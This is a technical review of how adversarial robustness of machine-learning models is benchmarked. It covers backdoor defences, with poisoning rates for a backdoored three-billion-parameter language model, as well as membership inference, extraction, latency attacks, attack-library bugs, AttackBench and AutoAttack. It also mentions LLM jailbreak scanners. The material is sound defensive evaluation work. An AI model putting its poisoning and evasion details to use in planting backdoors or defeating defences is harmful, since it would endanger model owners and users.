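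Testers need at least two numbers to judge a backdoor defence, because a defence can stop a backdoor by ruining the model. *SoK*, a review of backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), defines the attack success rate as the share of inputs containing the trigger that set off the backdoor. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the review's own tests on ImageNet, most defences either left the trigger working or reduced clean accuracy to almost zero. Only Metasift kept the attack success rate at 1% or less while clean accuracy stayed at roughly 66% to 80%.

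A trigger's success rate also has to be compared with a baseline, the rate for a model without the backdoor. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes a software library for testing how defences affect many kinds of attack. In one of its tests, on photographs of faces, a model with a backdoor gave the attacker's chosen label on about 96% of the images with the trigger. A model trained without the trigger gave that label on about 8% of them. An attack success rate of about 8% after a defence may therefore mean that the backdoor is gone.

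Tests with the same library show how much an attack's success depends on the number of training examples the attacker can poison. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters while training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With 67 poisoned reviews among 67,349, the trigger worked 98% of the time. With six, it worked 19% of the time on average over five runs, with results ranging from 2% to 34%. A benchmark that tested only one poisoning rate, or ran each test only once, could make the same attack look almost certain to work or almost useless.

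Published tests of backdoor defences are too varied to support many comparisons. Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers from 2018 to 2025. Of the defences they sorted by type of data, 140 worked with a single type, usually images, and 20 worked with several. Those 20 inspected the model's parameters more often than the single-type defences did, probably because every network has parameters, whatever data it processes.

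The choice of tests was narrow within the image domain too. More than 73% of the defences used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used the harder ImageNet. The five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier, and only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence. Many papers also left out one of the two basic measures, attack success rate and clean accuracy. Papers at AI conferences reported attack success rate for about 65% of defences and clean accuracy for 48%. At security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%.

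Most papers also did not discuss what a defence does to a model that has no backdoor. This may matter most to users, who will often run the defence on clean models and lose accuracy and computing time for no benefit. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting both. Their experiments took more than 170 days of computing, which helps explain why individual research groups test so little. The experiments used only three image datasets, so they do not show how the defences would perform on text or audio.

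### Membership inference and model extraction

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It changes no input, so it has no perturbation budget. The entries that matter in describing the attacker are the candidate records, the model's outputs and the computing time. One strong attack, for example, trains up to 256 substitute models on similar data to learn how a model responds to records it was trained on.

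Testers fix a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members whom the attacker wrongly names as members, and report the true-positive rate, the share of members whom the attacker correctly identifies. They do this because the overall share of correct guesses can hide serious leaks. An attacker who is right about a few people with near certainty may do more harm than one who is right about everyone slightly more often than chance.

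Waheed and colleagues report two results for the same attack that are similar in balanced accuracy but differ in the share of members found at a low false-positive rate. In their own test, on a deliberately overfitted model, the attack had a balanced accuracy of 60.7%, where guessing gives 50%, and found 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. In an earlier study on CIFAR-10, it had a balanced accuracy of 63.8% and found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of only 0.1%.

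Suppose each attacker examined 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The first would name 370 people as members and be wrong about 100 of them, while the second would name 850 and be wrong about 10. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, the second attacker could be almost sure that each person it named had the disease.

In model extraction, the attacker trains a copy of a model on that model's answers. The main measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer, right or wrong. Waheed and colleagues obtained a fidelity of almost 95% on a task with two possible answers, where both models were about 91% accurate. Much of that agreement would occur without copying, because any two models that are each right 91% of the time on such a task must agree on at least 82% of inputs. A benchmark should therefore report the agreement between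 independently trained models as a baseline.

Fidelity is also hard to interpret without the number of queries. A copy that takes a thousand queries is a far more practical threat than an equally good one that takes ten million, because the owner might notice or charge for that many. A curve of fidelity against queries would show this, much like the curves of accuracy against attack strength that Dong and colleagues recommend for evasion. Extraction results are also comparable only if the attackers received the same kind of information in the model's replies. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of interactions between defences and risks, describes attacks that use a model's explanations of its decisions to make an accurate copy with fewer queries.

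### Latency attacks

Latency attacks make a model slower or more expensive to run but may leave every prediction correct, so a classifier could have a robust accuracy of 100% while an attacker was making it useless. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers measure these attacks in incompatible ways, including milliseconds, energy, number of operations and rate of vehicle crashes. The field also has no standard threat model comparable to an ℓp budget.

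The basic measure is an amplification factor, which divides the time or other resources an attacked input uses by those that comparable ordinary inputs use. The choice of baseline can change the result greatly. In one attack that Gu and colleagues describe, a small device sent inputs it would normally process alone to a remote server, which raised the delay to about 11 milliseconds on two datasets. The increase was 22-fold on one dataset but only 1.5-fold on the other, because ordinary inputs in the second already needed the server more often.

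A large factor for one component may also have little effect on the whole system. If the component normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole system becomes slower by this factor:

1 + f(A − 1)

The formula assumes that the stages run one after another. Suppose a system takes 20 milliseconds, has a deadline of 30 milliseconds, and spends 10% of its time in the attacked stage. The attack has to slow that stage more than sixfold before the system misses the deadline. One attack on a self-driving car's object tracking made the tracking stage about 454 times slower on average but the whole camera system only 28 times slower. The formula implies that tracking normally took about 6% of the system's running time.

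Another example shows why testers should report accuracy and delay together. Object detectors first propose many boxes and then remove those that overlap. One attack raised the number of proposed boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the total delay from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, beyond the 30-millisecond limit its designers used. But the detector then found only 18% of the objects it had found before, so the slowdown was no longer hidden. A milder version preserved 64% of the detections, but its total delay was 24 milliseconds, within the limit.

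Gu and colleagues propose that every evaluation report five things:

- the threat model, including the attacker's access, knowledge and budget
- the cost, with at least one measure that does not depend on the hardware, such as the number of tokens a model generates
- the baseline, and whether it is an average or the most expensive ordinary input
- the effect on the whole system, such as missed deadlines or crashes
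- any limits or monitoring already in place when the tester ran the attack

They also want researchers to report the attacker's effort alongside the damage, which most papers do not do. A tenfold slowdown that takes only a prompt is a different threat from one that requires projecting a pattern onto the road. Effort is less informative about safety, however, since someone who wants to cause a single crash may be willing to put in a great deal of effort.

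These proposals fit the attack record well. The threat model gives the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, while the other items describe the result and the test conditions. The proposals would also have exposed some weak results sooner. Gu and colleagues describe an independent check of four attacks on object detectors across seven hardware platforms and 15 models. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the detector, so an attacker would have to know exactly which version and size the target used.

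### Mismatched attackers and unfamiliar data

Attackers often lack a copy of the target and have to work with a similar model. Deepfakes are images or videos in which software has altered or invented a person's face, and in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) built a benchmark for deepfake detectors around such mismatches. They tested five detectors against three evasion attacks: FGSM, PGD and FPBA. FPBA also manipulates the frequency patterns that some detectors look for. They trained the detectors on videos from FaceForensics++ and ran the attacks on both that collection and another, Celeb-DF.

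They then retrained the detectors with adversarial examples included. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three attacks. "Same model" means the attacker used the target's architecture to make the adversarial examples.

| Adversarial training | Familiar data, same model | Familiar data, other model | New data, same model | New data, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
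| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA, from all five architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, from all five architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal on familiar data, but most versions of it made the attacks more successful on new data. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had adapted too closely to the adversarial examples in their training set. On ordinary Celeb-DF images, the detectors separated real faces from fake ones slightly better than before, so the defence did not simply make them worse in general.

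The best figures probably overstate the detectors' robustness. Serrano and colleagues made all the test examples on the original detectors and reused them on the adversarially retrained ones, which repeats DEEPSEC's main fault. The 1.1% shows that the retrained detectors resist old examples, but a fresh attack on those detectors might do much better. The increases on new data are more reliable evidence of weakness, since an attack made without access to the retrained detector still succeeded more often.

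The success rate counts all attacked images that the detector misclassifies, which may include some that it would have misclassified without the attack, and the detectors were clearly less accurate on Celeb-DF even before the attack. The attacker's models and the target were also all trained on FaceForensics++, so the benchmark tests attacks on images unfamiliar to both sides, but not attacks by someone whose training data differs from the defender's.

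Unfamiliar data caused even more trouble in network security. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models to detect attacks on networks of industrial devices. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most attacks and raises few false alarms. All four models scored about 0.97 on the network where they were trained. Without further training, they scored between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second network and between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third.

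A change in the data explains much of the fall. The models relied heavily on broad categories of network port, the numbered channels through which devices communicate. One model's most important clue was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic on the original network but in 0.42% and 0.09% on the other two.

The scores also depended on how common attacks were in the test data. On the network with the lowest scores, one model caught 98% of attacks, but about 93% of its alarms were false. Hakim and colleagues report that this network looked easier than the other on samples with balanced classes and harder on natural samples. However, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that attacks made up about 37% of one "balanced" sample and 10% of the other. The comparison therefore shows how strongly F1 depends on the share of attacks, but not how the networks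 would compare on truly balanced samples. A shared benchmark should report the percentage of attacks in every test set.

Hakim and colleagues then ran a black-box evasion attack on 100 examples from the original network. Two of the models, a decision tree and a small convolutional network, lost about 45 percentage points of accuracy. The other two lost 88 points, even though one of them had done best on one of the new networks. Efficiency did not predict robustness either, since the two models that lost 88 points were the smallest and the largest of the four.

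The results show that doing well on one of these properties doesn't remove the need to test the others, but four models and one run of 100 examples are too few to show that the properties are unrelated in general. The attack would also make a poor entry in a shared benchmark, because its description gives no limit on the size of the changes and no check that the altered records could occur as real traffic. All 16 features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the port number is below 1,024, so a fractional change to one of them has no meaning on a network.

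### How a defence against one attack affects others

Even with a separate test for each attack, researchers will miss a defence's effects on other risks if they test it only against the attack it was designed to stop. Duddu and colleagues surveyed how seven kinds of defence affect eight kinds of risk, and found that many of the defences make another risk worse. Of the 56 combinations, they list 14 that nobody had studied.

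They suggest that overfitting and memorisation explain most of these effects. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data, and it memorises a record when its answer for that record depends on having seen it. Adversarial training, for example, makes the model fit both its original training examples and altered copies of them. This can widen the difference between its behaviour on training records and other records, which membership inference attacks exploit. The survey also cites evidence that adversarial training makes it easier to reconstruct training data and to copy the model.

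Removing outliers, the unusual records in a dataset, is a defence against poisoning because poisoned records often look unusual. But it can reduce privacy for the records that remain. Outliers are the easiest targets for membership inference, but when researchers removed them and retrained the model, it memorised other records, which became easier to identify than before.

Differential privacy, by contrast, reduces memorisation. During training, the developer limits how much each record can influence the model and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be nearly the same without any one record. A smaller privacy budget means stronger protection. Differential privacy reduces membership inference but can move the boundary between classes closer to the training records, so that smaller changes to an input can cause an error. According to Duddu and colleagues, it can also mask gradients,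 so a tester who used only gradient attacks might conclude that it had improved robustness. Other work has found a real improvement under some training settings, so it is not settled whether differential privacy helps or harms robustness.

Waheed and colleagues measured how differential privacy affects a backdoor in the language model that classifies film reviews. The table shows the attack success rate.

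| Poisoned reviews | No defence | Privacy budget of 8 | Privacy budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

A benchmark with a single poisoning rate could have rated differential privacy as either excellent or worthless against a backdoor, depending on the rate. The technique, which was designed for privacy, almost eliminated the backdoor when 67 reviews were poisoned. It did practically nothing when 3,367 were poisoned, and still reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews by up to 7.6 percentage points at the stricter privacy budget. This is probably because differential privacy limits the influence of each record separately, so a few poisoned records have little effect, but thousands that all push the model in the same direction can still teach it the trigger.

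The evidence linking adversarial training to extraction is weaker. Waheed and colleagues trained image classifiers with increasingly large perturbation budgets and then copied them. On a set of face photographs, the copies' fidelity rose from 88% at the smallest budget to almost 100% at the largest. They conclude that adversarial training may make models easier to steal, but add that the effect could come from poor training. For the faces, poor training seems at least as likely an explanation, because the original model's accuracy fell from 81% to 66% over the same range, and a model that has learned little may be very easy to imitate.

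They also did not copy an undefended model in that experiment, but a different experiment in the same paper allows a rough comparison. On CIFAR-10, copies of an undefended model had a fidelity of 86.5%, while copies of the adversarially trained models had between 79% and 87%. So on this dataset, the defence did not clearly help an attacker copy the model.

Some interactions were negligible. When Waheed and colleagues removed 40% of the records from a census dataset as outliers, the model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 77.6%, but the fidelity of a stolen copy stayed at about 99%.

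Results vary so much with the dataset and settings that nobody can reliably predict them from the type of defence. A shared benchmark would therefore have to run its evasion, backdoor, privacy, extraction and latency tests on each model with and without its defence. It should also report the results separately, since combining them into one number requires deciding how much each risk matters. Testing combinations of defences is harder still. Adversarial training and differential privacy, for example, both change how a model learns, and the AMULET library cannot yet apply them together.

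## Building the attack library

Separate tests for evasion, backdoors, privacy, extraction and latency require working code for many attacks, and a robustness score is no more reliable than that code. The original argument for sharing attack code, made in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), was that when each team writes its own attacks, a good result may mean either that the model is robust or just that the implementation is weak. DEEPSEC's faulty attacks later showed that a shared platform can have the same problem.

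### What a library does

An evasion library first wraps the model in a standard interface so that the same attack code can get predictions and gradients from any network. It then checks that the inputs have the right format, runs the attack within the perturbation budget and any compute limit, and returns the best altered input it found.

An error at any of these steps usually makes the model look safer than it is, because the prediction stays correct whether the attack is broken or the model is robust. The history of Foolbox has several examples. Models often rescale an image before processing it, and the attack needs a gradient that accounts for the rescaling. Version 0.9.0 corrected this calculation and added numerical tests of the gradients, according to the change log on Safety CLI's *Foolbox* page.

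Version 3.3.3 added a check that the inputs lie within the model's expected range. Without it, a tester might set ε = 8/255, which is meant for brightness values from 0 to 1, for a model whose values run from 0 to 255. The attack could then change each pixel by only about 0.03 of a brightness step and would almost always fail. According to Safety CLI, the same release fixed a group of attacks called AdamPGD that did not use Adam, the optimisation method in their name.

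The most widespread error was in the last step, returning the result. An attack can find an adversarial example partway through its search and then move away from it. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD attack in the four most-used Python libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image it tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

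Unnoticed crashes can also inflate a robustness score. Suppose an attack would fool a model on every image, but the attack crashes on one batch in ten and the test program keeps the original images for that batch. If the model classifies those images correctly, the program reports a robust accuracy of 10% instead of 0%.

Errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. This happens when an attack changes an input by more than its budget allows, so a library should itself measure every change an attack returns.

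### Detecting a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues, who include Carlini, list six ways in which a gradient-based attack can fail and give an automatic test for each.

| Problem | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the step that blocks the gradient |
| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many random changes |
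| Wrong image returned | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best image |
| Search stopped too early | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Poor substitute model | The attack fools the substitute but not the target | Attack the whole defended model |
| Search stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use another loss function |

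The last test works because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture with one from another class. Adversarial examples must exist, so if the attack finds none, its search is faulty.

Pintor and colleagues tried the tests on defences that other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed, and on a detector of adversarial inputs. They repeated the original attacks on 100 images per defence, then used the tests' warnings to repair them. They also ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two loss functions. Cross-entropy uses the probabilities the model assigns to each class, while DLR (difference of logits ratio) uses the raw scores from which the model computes those probabilities. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the defences.

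| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

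Neither cross-entropy nor DLR is the better loss function against every defence. Defensive distillation pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that cross-entropy gives no usable gradient, a problem DLR avoids. Against Deep Neural Rejection, DLR was weaker because the model gives nearly equal raw scores to unfamiliar images. A library that offers only one of these losses, or runs only one by default, will overestimate the robustness of some defences by a wide margin.

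Small settings mattered just as much. For ensemble diversity, the only change to the attack was running PGD for 100 steps instead of 10, which reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. For k-Winners-Take-All, the original attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23 of the 100 images. Returning those examples alone would have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%.

The tests raised no warnings for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. They also worked on two malware detectors and a model that recognises spoken keywords, so they are not limited to images.

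However, a warning doesn't prove that a score is wrong. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more recent defences, most of them from RobustBench. Even with no limit on how much it could change an image, the attack still failed on two to ten of the ten images checked per defence. They call these evaluations unreliable but did not go on to find a stronger attack. A lack of warnings also proves little, since the tests cover only known failures.

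### How AttackBench tests attacks

These tests show whether an attack run has gone wrong, but not which attack a tester should choose. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and the inventors' own code, on nine networks and two datasets.

AttackBench has five stages. In the first, it selects five networks that classify CIFAR-10 images and four that classify ImageNet images. Each group contains an undefended network and several with different defences. The second stage runs the attacks under the same computing limit. The third compares each attack's result on each network with the best result any attack achieved there. The fourth averages these comparisons over the networks, and the fifth ranks the attacks separately for each norm.

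Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 implementations on the CIFAR-10 networks but only 35 on ImageNet, leaving out many of the weaker ones to save computing. That makes 650 combinations of implementation and network, although the paper reports 815.

The computing limit is 2,000 passes through the network per image. A forward pass turns an input into a prediction, and a backward pass works back through the network to compute the gradient. Many attacks use one of each per step, so they can run for 1,000 steps. An attack that computes two gradients separately at each step uses three passes, so it can run for only 666 steps.

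Counting steps alone would hide such differences. For example, Foolbox and ART both implement EAD, an attack that looks for small changes under the ℓ1 norm. On CIFAR-10, Foolbox's version made 923 forward and 923 backward passes, while ART's made 334 forward and 1,665 backward, or about five backward passes for each forward pass. ART's version used almost the whole allowance but probably took far fewer steps, which may be why it scored 53% on AttackBench's main measure while Foolbox's scored 70%.

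AttackBench enforces the limit without altering the attacks, by putting the network in a wrapper that counts the passes. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found up to that point.

AttackBench scores each attack on the best image it finds, which corrects the fault in libraries that return the last image instead. This makes the comparison fair, but a tester who runs the same code straight from the library may get a weaker result than the attack's AttackBench rank suggests.

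For fixed-budget attacks, AttackBench searches for the smallest successful budget, as Dong and colleagues did. It runs each attack at ten values of ε, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until it has one value that works and one that doesn't. It then uses the remaining runs to narrow the gap between them. All ten runs share the 2,000 passes.

### Local and global optimality

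For each attack, AttackBench plots the network's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. AttackBench also draws a curve called the lower envelope from the smallest successful perturbation that any tested attack found for each image, so no tested attack's curve can fall below it.

Local optimality measures how close an attack comes to the envelope on a single network:

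local optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the network's accuracy before any attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the envelope reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the area under the envelope. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of ρε₀ under its curve, so it scores 0. An attack that matches the envelope scores 1, or 100%.

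Each area A is easy to calculate by hand. It is the average, over all images, of the smallest change with which the attack succeeded. A failed attack, or one that needs a change larger than ε₀, counts as ε₀. An image that the network misclassified from the start counts as zero. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and two attacks need the following changes, in brightness steps.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Lower envelope |
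|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | Failed | 8 |
| Average, with a failure counted as 8 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The accuracy before the attack is 1 and ε₀ is 8, so ρε₀ is also 8. Attack A scores (8 − 4.5)/(8 − 4), or 87.5%, and attack B scores (8 − 5)/(8 − 4), or 75%. Neither reaches 100%, because each found a smaller change than the other on at least one image.

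Global optimality is the average of an attack's local optimality over all the networks for a dataset. The average matters because an attack can do well on one network and poorly on another. VFGA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, had a local optimality of 94% on a CIFAR-10 network with a certified defence, but 67% on the undefended one.

Only a few attacks came close to the envelope. On CIFAR-10, the best global scores were 98.4% for the ℓ0 norm, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞, each from a different attack. Since no attack reached 100%, a tester gains something by combining several. None of the best attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all controlled the length of each step separately from the size of the gradient.

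### One attack in several libraries

In the best-known result, the original APGD code had a global optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, while ART's version had about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference mainly to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points, compared with one in the original. The extra starts use up passes at large budgets, so the attack reaches its pass limit before trying smaller budgets.

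A tester with no computing limit might well want five starts, since a single search can get stuck. The 26% therefore measures ART's default under a limit of 2,000 passes and doesn't show that the code is wrong. The algorithms may also differ, because the results table lists the 90.9% under APGD-ℓ1, a variant designed for that norm, and the 26% under plain APGD. Under the ℓ∞ norm, where both entries are plain APGD, the gap was smaller but still large, at 97.5% against 77.5%.

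A second discrepancy is harder to catch because it didn't appear on CIFAR-10, where the original APGD and the version in AdvLib, another attack library, gave similar results. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97% under ℓ∞, while the original scored only 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR loss by default.

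Library developers should test their attacks against the inventors' code on more than one dataset, since a comparison on CIFAR-10 alone would have found no problem in this case. The original code was also the weaker of the two here, so a new version that matches the original may have the same weakness. Developers should look into any large difference, whichever version does better.

Cinà and colleagues also found crashes. The original code for an attack called BB stops if any image in the batch is still classified correctly after the first step. In TorchAttacks, one unexpected label can crash the DeepFool attack for a whole batch. Foolbox's version of an attack called FMN crashes under the ℓ0 norm.

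They also checked how often each attack succeeded with no limit on how much it could change the image, a setting in which a working attack should always succeed. Foolbox's version of BB succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm. A library could run this check automatically on a few images before every test.

### The main libraries

The libraries differ greatly in scope and in how actively developers maintain them.

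| Tool | Data | Attacks | Latest release found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Mostly images | Evasion | 4.0.0, July 2021 |
| Foolbox | Mostly images | Evasion | 3.3.4, March 2024 |
| ART | Images, tables, audio, video | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| garak | Text, with some images and audio | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and others | 0.18.0, late 2026 |
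| PyRIT | Generative models and applications | Automated scans and multi-turn attacks | 1.2.1, late 2026 |

CleverHans offers reference versions of attacks for three programming frameworks. Snyk's *cleverhans* page dates the latest release to 24 July 2021. Pintor and colleagues found the last-image fault in that release, so anyone who installs it presumably still gets the faulty PGD.

Foolbox also supports three frameworks but has a single code base for all of them. Rauber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Foolbox Native* that attack developers therefore don't have to write the same attack several times, which removes one source of inconsistency. PyPI, the main index of Python software, lists no Foolbox release after March 2024, although ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the code in December 2025.

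ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, comes closest to a cross-domain library, since it covers four types of attack and many types of data. However, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry, one component in versions up to 1.20.1 can run an attacker's code when it loads a model file. This security flaw is especially dangerous for a public platform, which has to load models from strangers and should therefore open each one in an isolated environment.

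Tools for language models are under much more active development. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* has more than 190 probes, which are sets of prompts designed to make a model fail. Separate components connect garak to the model, alter the prompts and check the replies. *Garak Evaluar*, a consultancy's review, lists three releases between May and September 2026. Version 0.18.0 was out by early December.

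Microsoft's *PyRIT* combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a programming framework. Its attacks can adapt over several turns of a conversation. Another review by the same consultancy, *PyRIT Assess*, dates version 1.0.0 to July 2026 and notes that it included techniques copied from garak. These copies need to be compared with the originals, as APGD did.

The crash problem also affects language-model tools. For testing new components, garak includes a dummy model that always returns an empty reply. A check for harmful text would find nothing wrong with empty replies, so a broken connection that returned nothing could look like a perfectly safe model. garak writes errors and attempt records to separate files. Testers should count the errors and report them separately from refusals.

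*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports more than 346 automated software tests for the Auto-ART platform. Such tests can confirm that an attack runs and returns a valid result, but they show how strong the attack is only if they compare it with a known good version.

### Versions and stored results

Because developers fix and remove attacks, a library's name isn't enough to identify a test. Results from AdamPGD before and after Foolbox 3.3.3, for example, come from different algorithms. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page records that this version dropped two old programming frameworks, along with any attacks written only for them. CleverHans's early documentation included a request that users report benchmarks with a numbered release. Old versions also stay in use for a long time. In mid-2026, more than a third of recent ART downloads were of versions other than the latest, according to pepy.tech's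 *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page.

A benchmark should therefore record the library's version and every setting, including the defaults. It should also store the result for each input, since a summary percentage doesn't show which images an attack succeeded on. For each image, AttackBench saves the number of passes, the running time, the size of the change the attack returned and the size of the best change it found. If the two sizes differ, the attack has discarded a better result.

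AttackBench identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from the image's contents. Even a slight change to the image changes the hash. Researchers can therefore confirm that they tested the same images without sharing the images themselves, which might breach a licence.

Stored results also reduce the computation needed to add an attack. The developer runs only the new attack, on the same images and networks with the same limit. AttackBench then compares the new attack's smallest change for each image with the envelope, lowers the envelope where the new attack did better, and recalculates all the scores from the saved results. Adding a network takes more computation because every attack has to run on it.

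Developers can submit their results as files, which saves the organisers computation but requires them to place some trust in the developers. If a file gives the size of a change but not the changed image, no one can confirm that the change fools the network. Organisers could ask for the changed images or rerun a random sample.

### Limits of the envelope

The envelope is only the best result of the attacks in the benchmark, so the true worst case may be lower. In the example with four images, suppose a third attack succeeds with changes of 1, 1, 4 and 6. The envelope now reaches zero at 6, and attack A's score falls from 87.5% to about 67%, although attack A has not changed. An optimality score is therefore relative to the attacks in the benchmark, and a high score doesn't show that an attack finds most of a network's weaknesses.

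This matters most when all the attacks fail for the same reason. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench uses k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with the noisy gradients. Pintor and colleagues reduced its robust accuracy to 9% by averaging the gradient over 2,000 random changes and running more steps, while APGD left it at 28% or more. AttackBench ran nearly all its attacks with default settings and made no such adjustment for this network. Even so, three attacks had local optimality scores above 90% under the ℓ0 norm. They could have scored this high whether they came close to the true worst case or all stopped well short of it.

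AttackBench is also limited to gradient-based, untargeted attacks on image classifiers. A black-box attack such as NATTACK could lower the envelope. In tests by Dong and colleagues, NATTACK did more damage than a white-box attack to two of the defences. Cinà and colleagues plan to add attacks that don't use gradients, and they believe the method would suit other domains such as malware detection.

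For malware, the number of changed bytes could replace ε. For jailbreaks, a benchmark could plot success against the number of queries, but the area under that curve would measure the attacker's effort rather than how far the prompt had changed.

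## Fixed attack suites and attacks fitted to each defence

Once a benchmark has a library of correct attacks, its organisers can run the same attacks with the same settings on every model. This takes little effort, is easy to repeat and gives comparable scores, but a developer can then build a defence that stops only those attacks, intentionally or not. Alternatively, someone can study each defence and design an attack against it, called an adaptive attack. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it takes skilled work for every defence, and no two defences face quite the same test.

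Tests with fixed attacks also vary in strength. The weakest replay stored inputs, as DEEPSEC did with its adversarial examples and as many tests of language models do with lists of old jailbreaks. A defence can pass these tests just by recognising the inputs. Passing is much harder if the tester fixes only the algorithms and runs them afresh on each model, because the search then uses that model's own gradients and scores. An adaptive attacker goes further and changes the algorithm too, for example by approximating a step that blocks the gradient.

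### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the standard suite of fixed algorithms for image classifiers. It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss
2. APGD with DLR loss
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image into a chosen wrong class
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses only the model's scores

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Suppose a model correctly classifies 85 of 100 images. The first attack breaks 30 of them, so the second runs on the remaining 55. If the second attack breaks four, the third breaks one and the fourth breaks none, 50 of the 100 images remain correctly classified, and robust accuracy is 50%.

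Users don't have to tune any of AutoAttack's four attacks. According to Talluri, its inventors ran it on more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than ten percentage points. But newer attacks can outperform a fixed suite. Talluri cites one that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### RobustBench's rules

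*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) builds its leaderboards around AutoAttack. The attack may change an image by at most 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and by at most 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Separate leaderboards measure average accuracy on images with common corruptions.

The benchmark excludes three kinds of model:

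- Models with zero gradients, for instance because they round off the pixel values. Gradient attacks get no direction from them, and the alternatives are weaker or need fitting by hand.
- Models that make random choices while classifying. The same image can get different answers on different runs, so even robust accuracy needs a new definition.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction. Computing a gradient through such a process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

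Croce and colleagues argue that these defences usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They accept that randomness can sometimes help and that their rules may bias the leaderboard, but they value a reliable score more than openness to every defence. They would lift the rules if someone developed a reliable standard test for the excluded models. Excluding these defences seems sensible for a ranking, but it leaves people who want to use one without a score.

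To enter a model, developers must publish a paper about it and provide its weights so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. If developers don't provide the weights, the organisers list the model only temporarily and mark its result as unverified.

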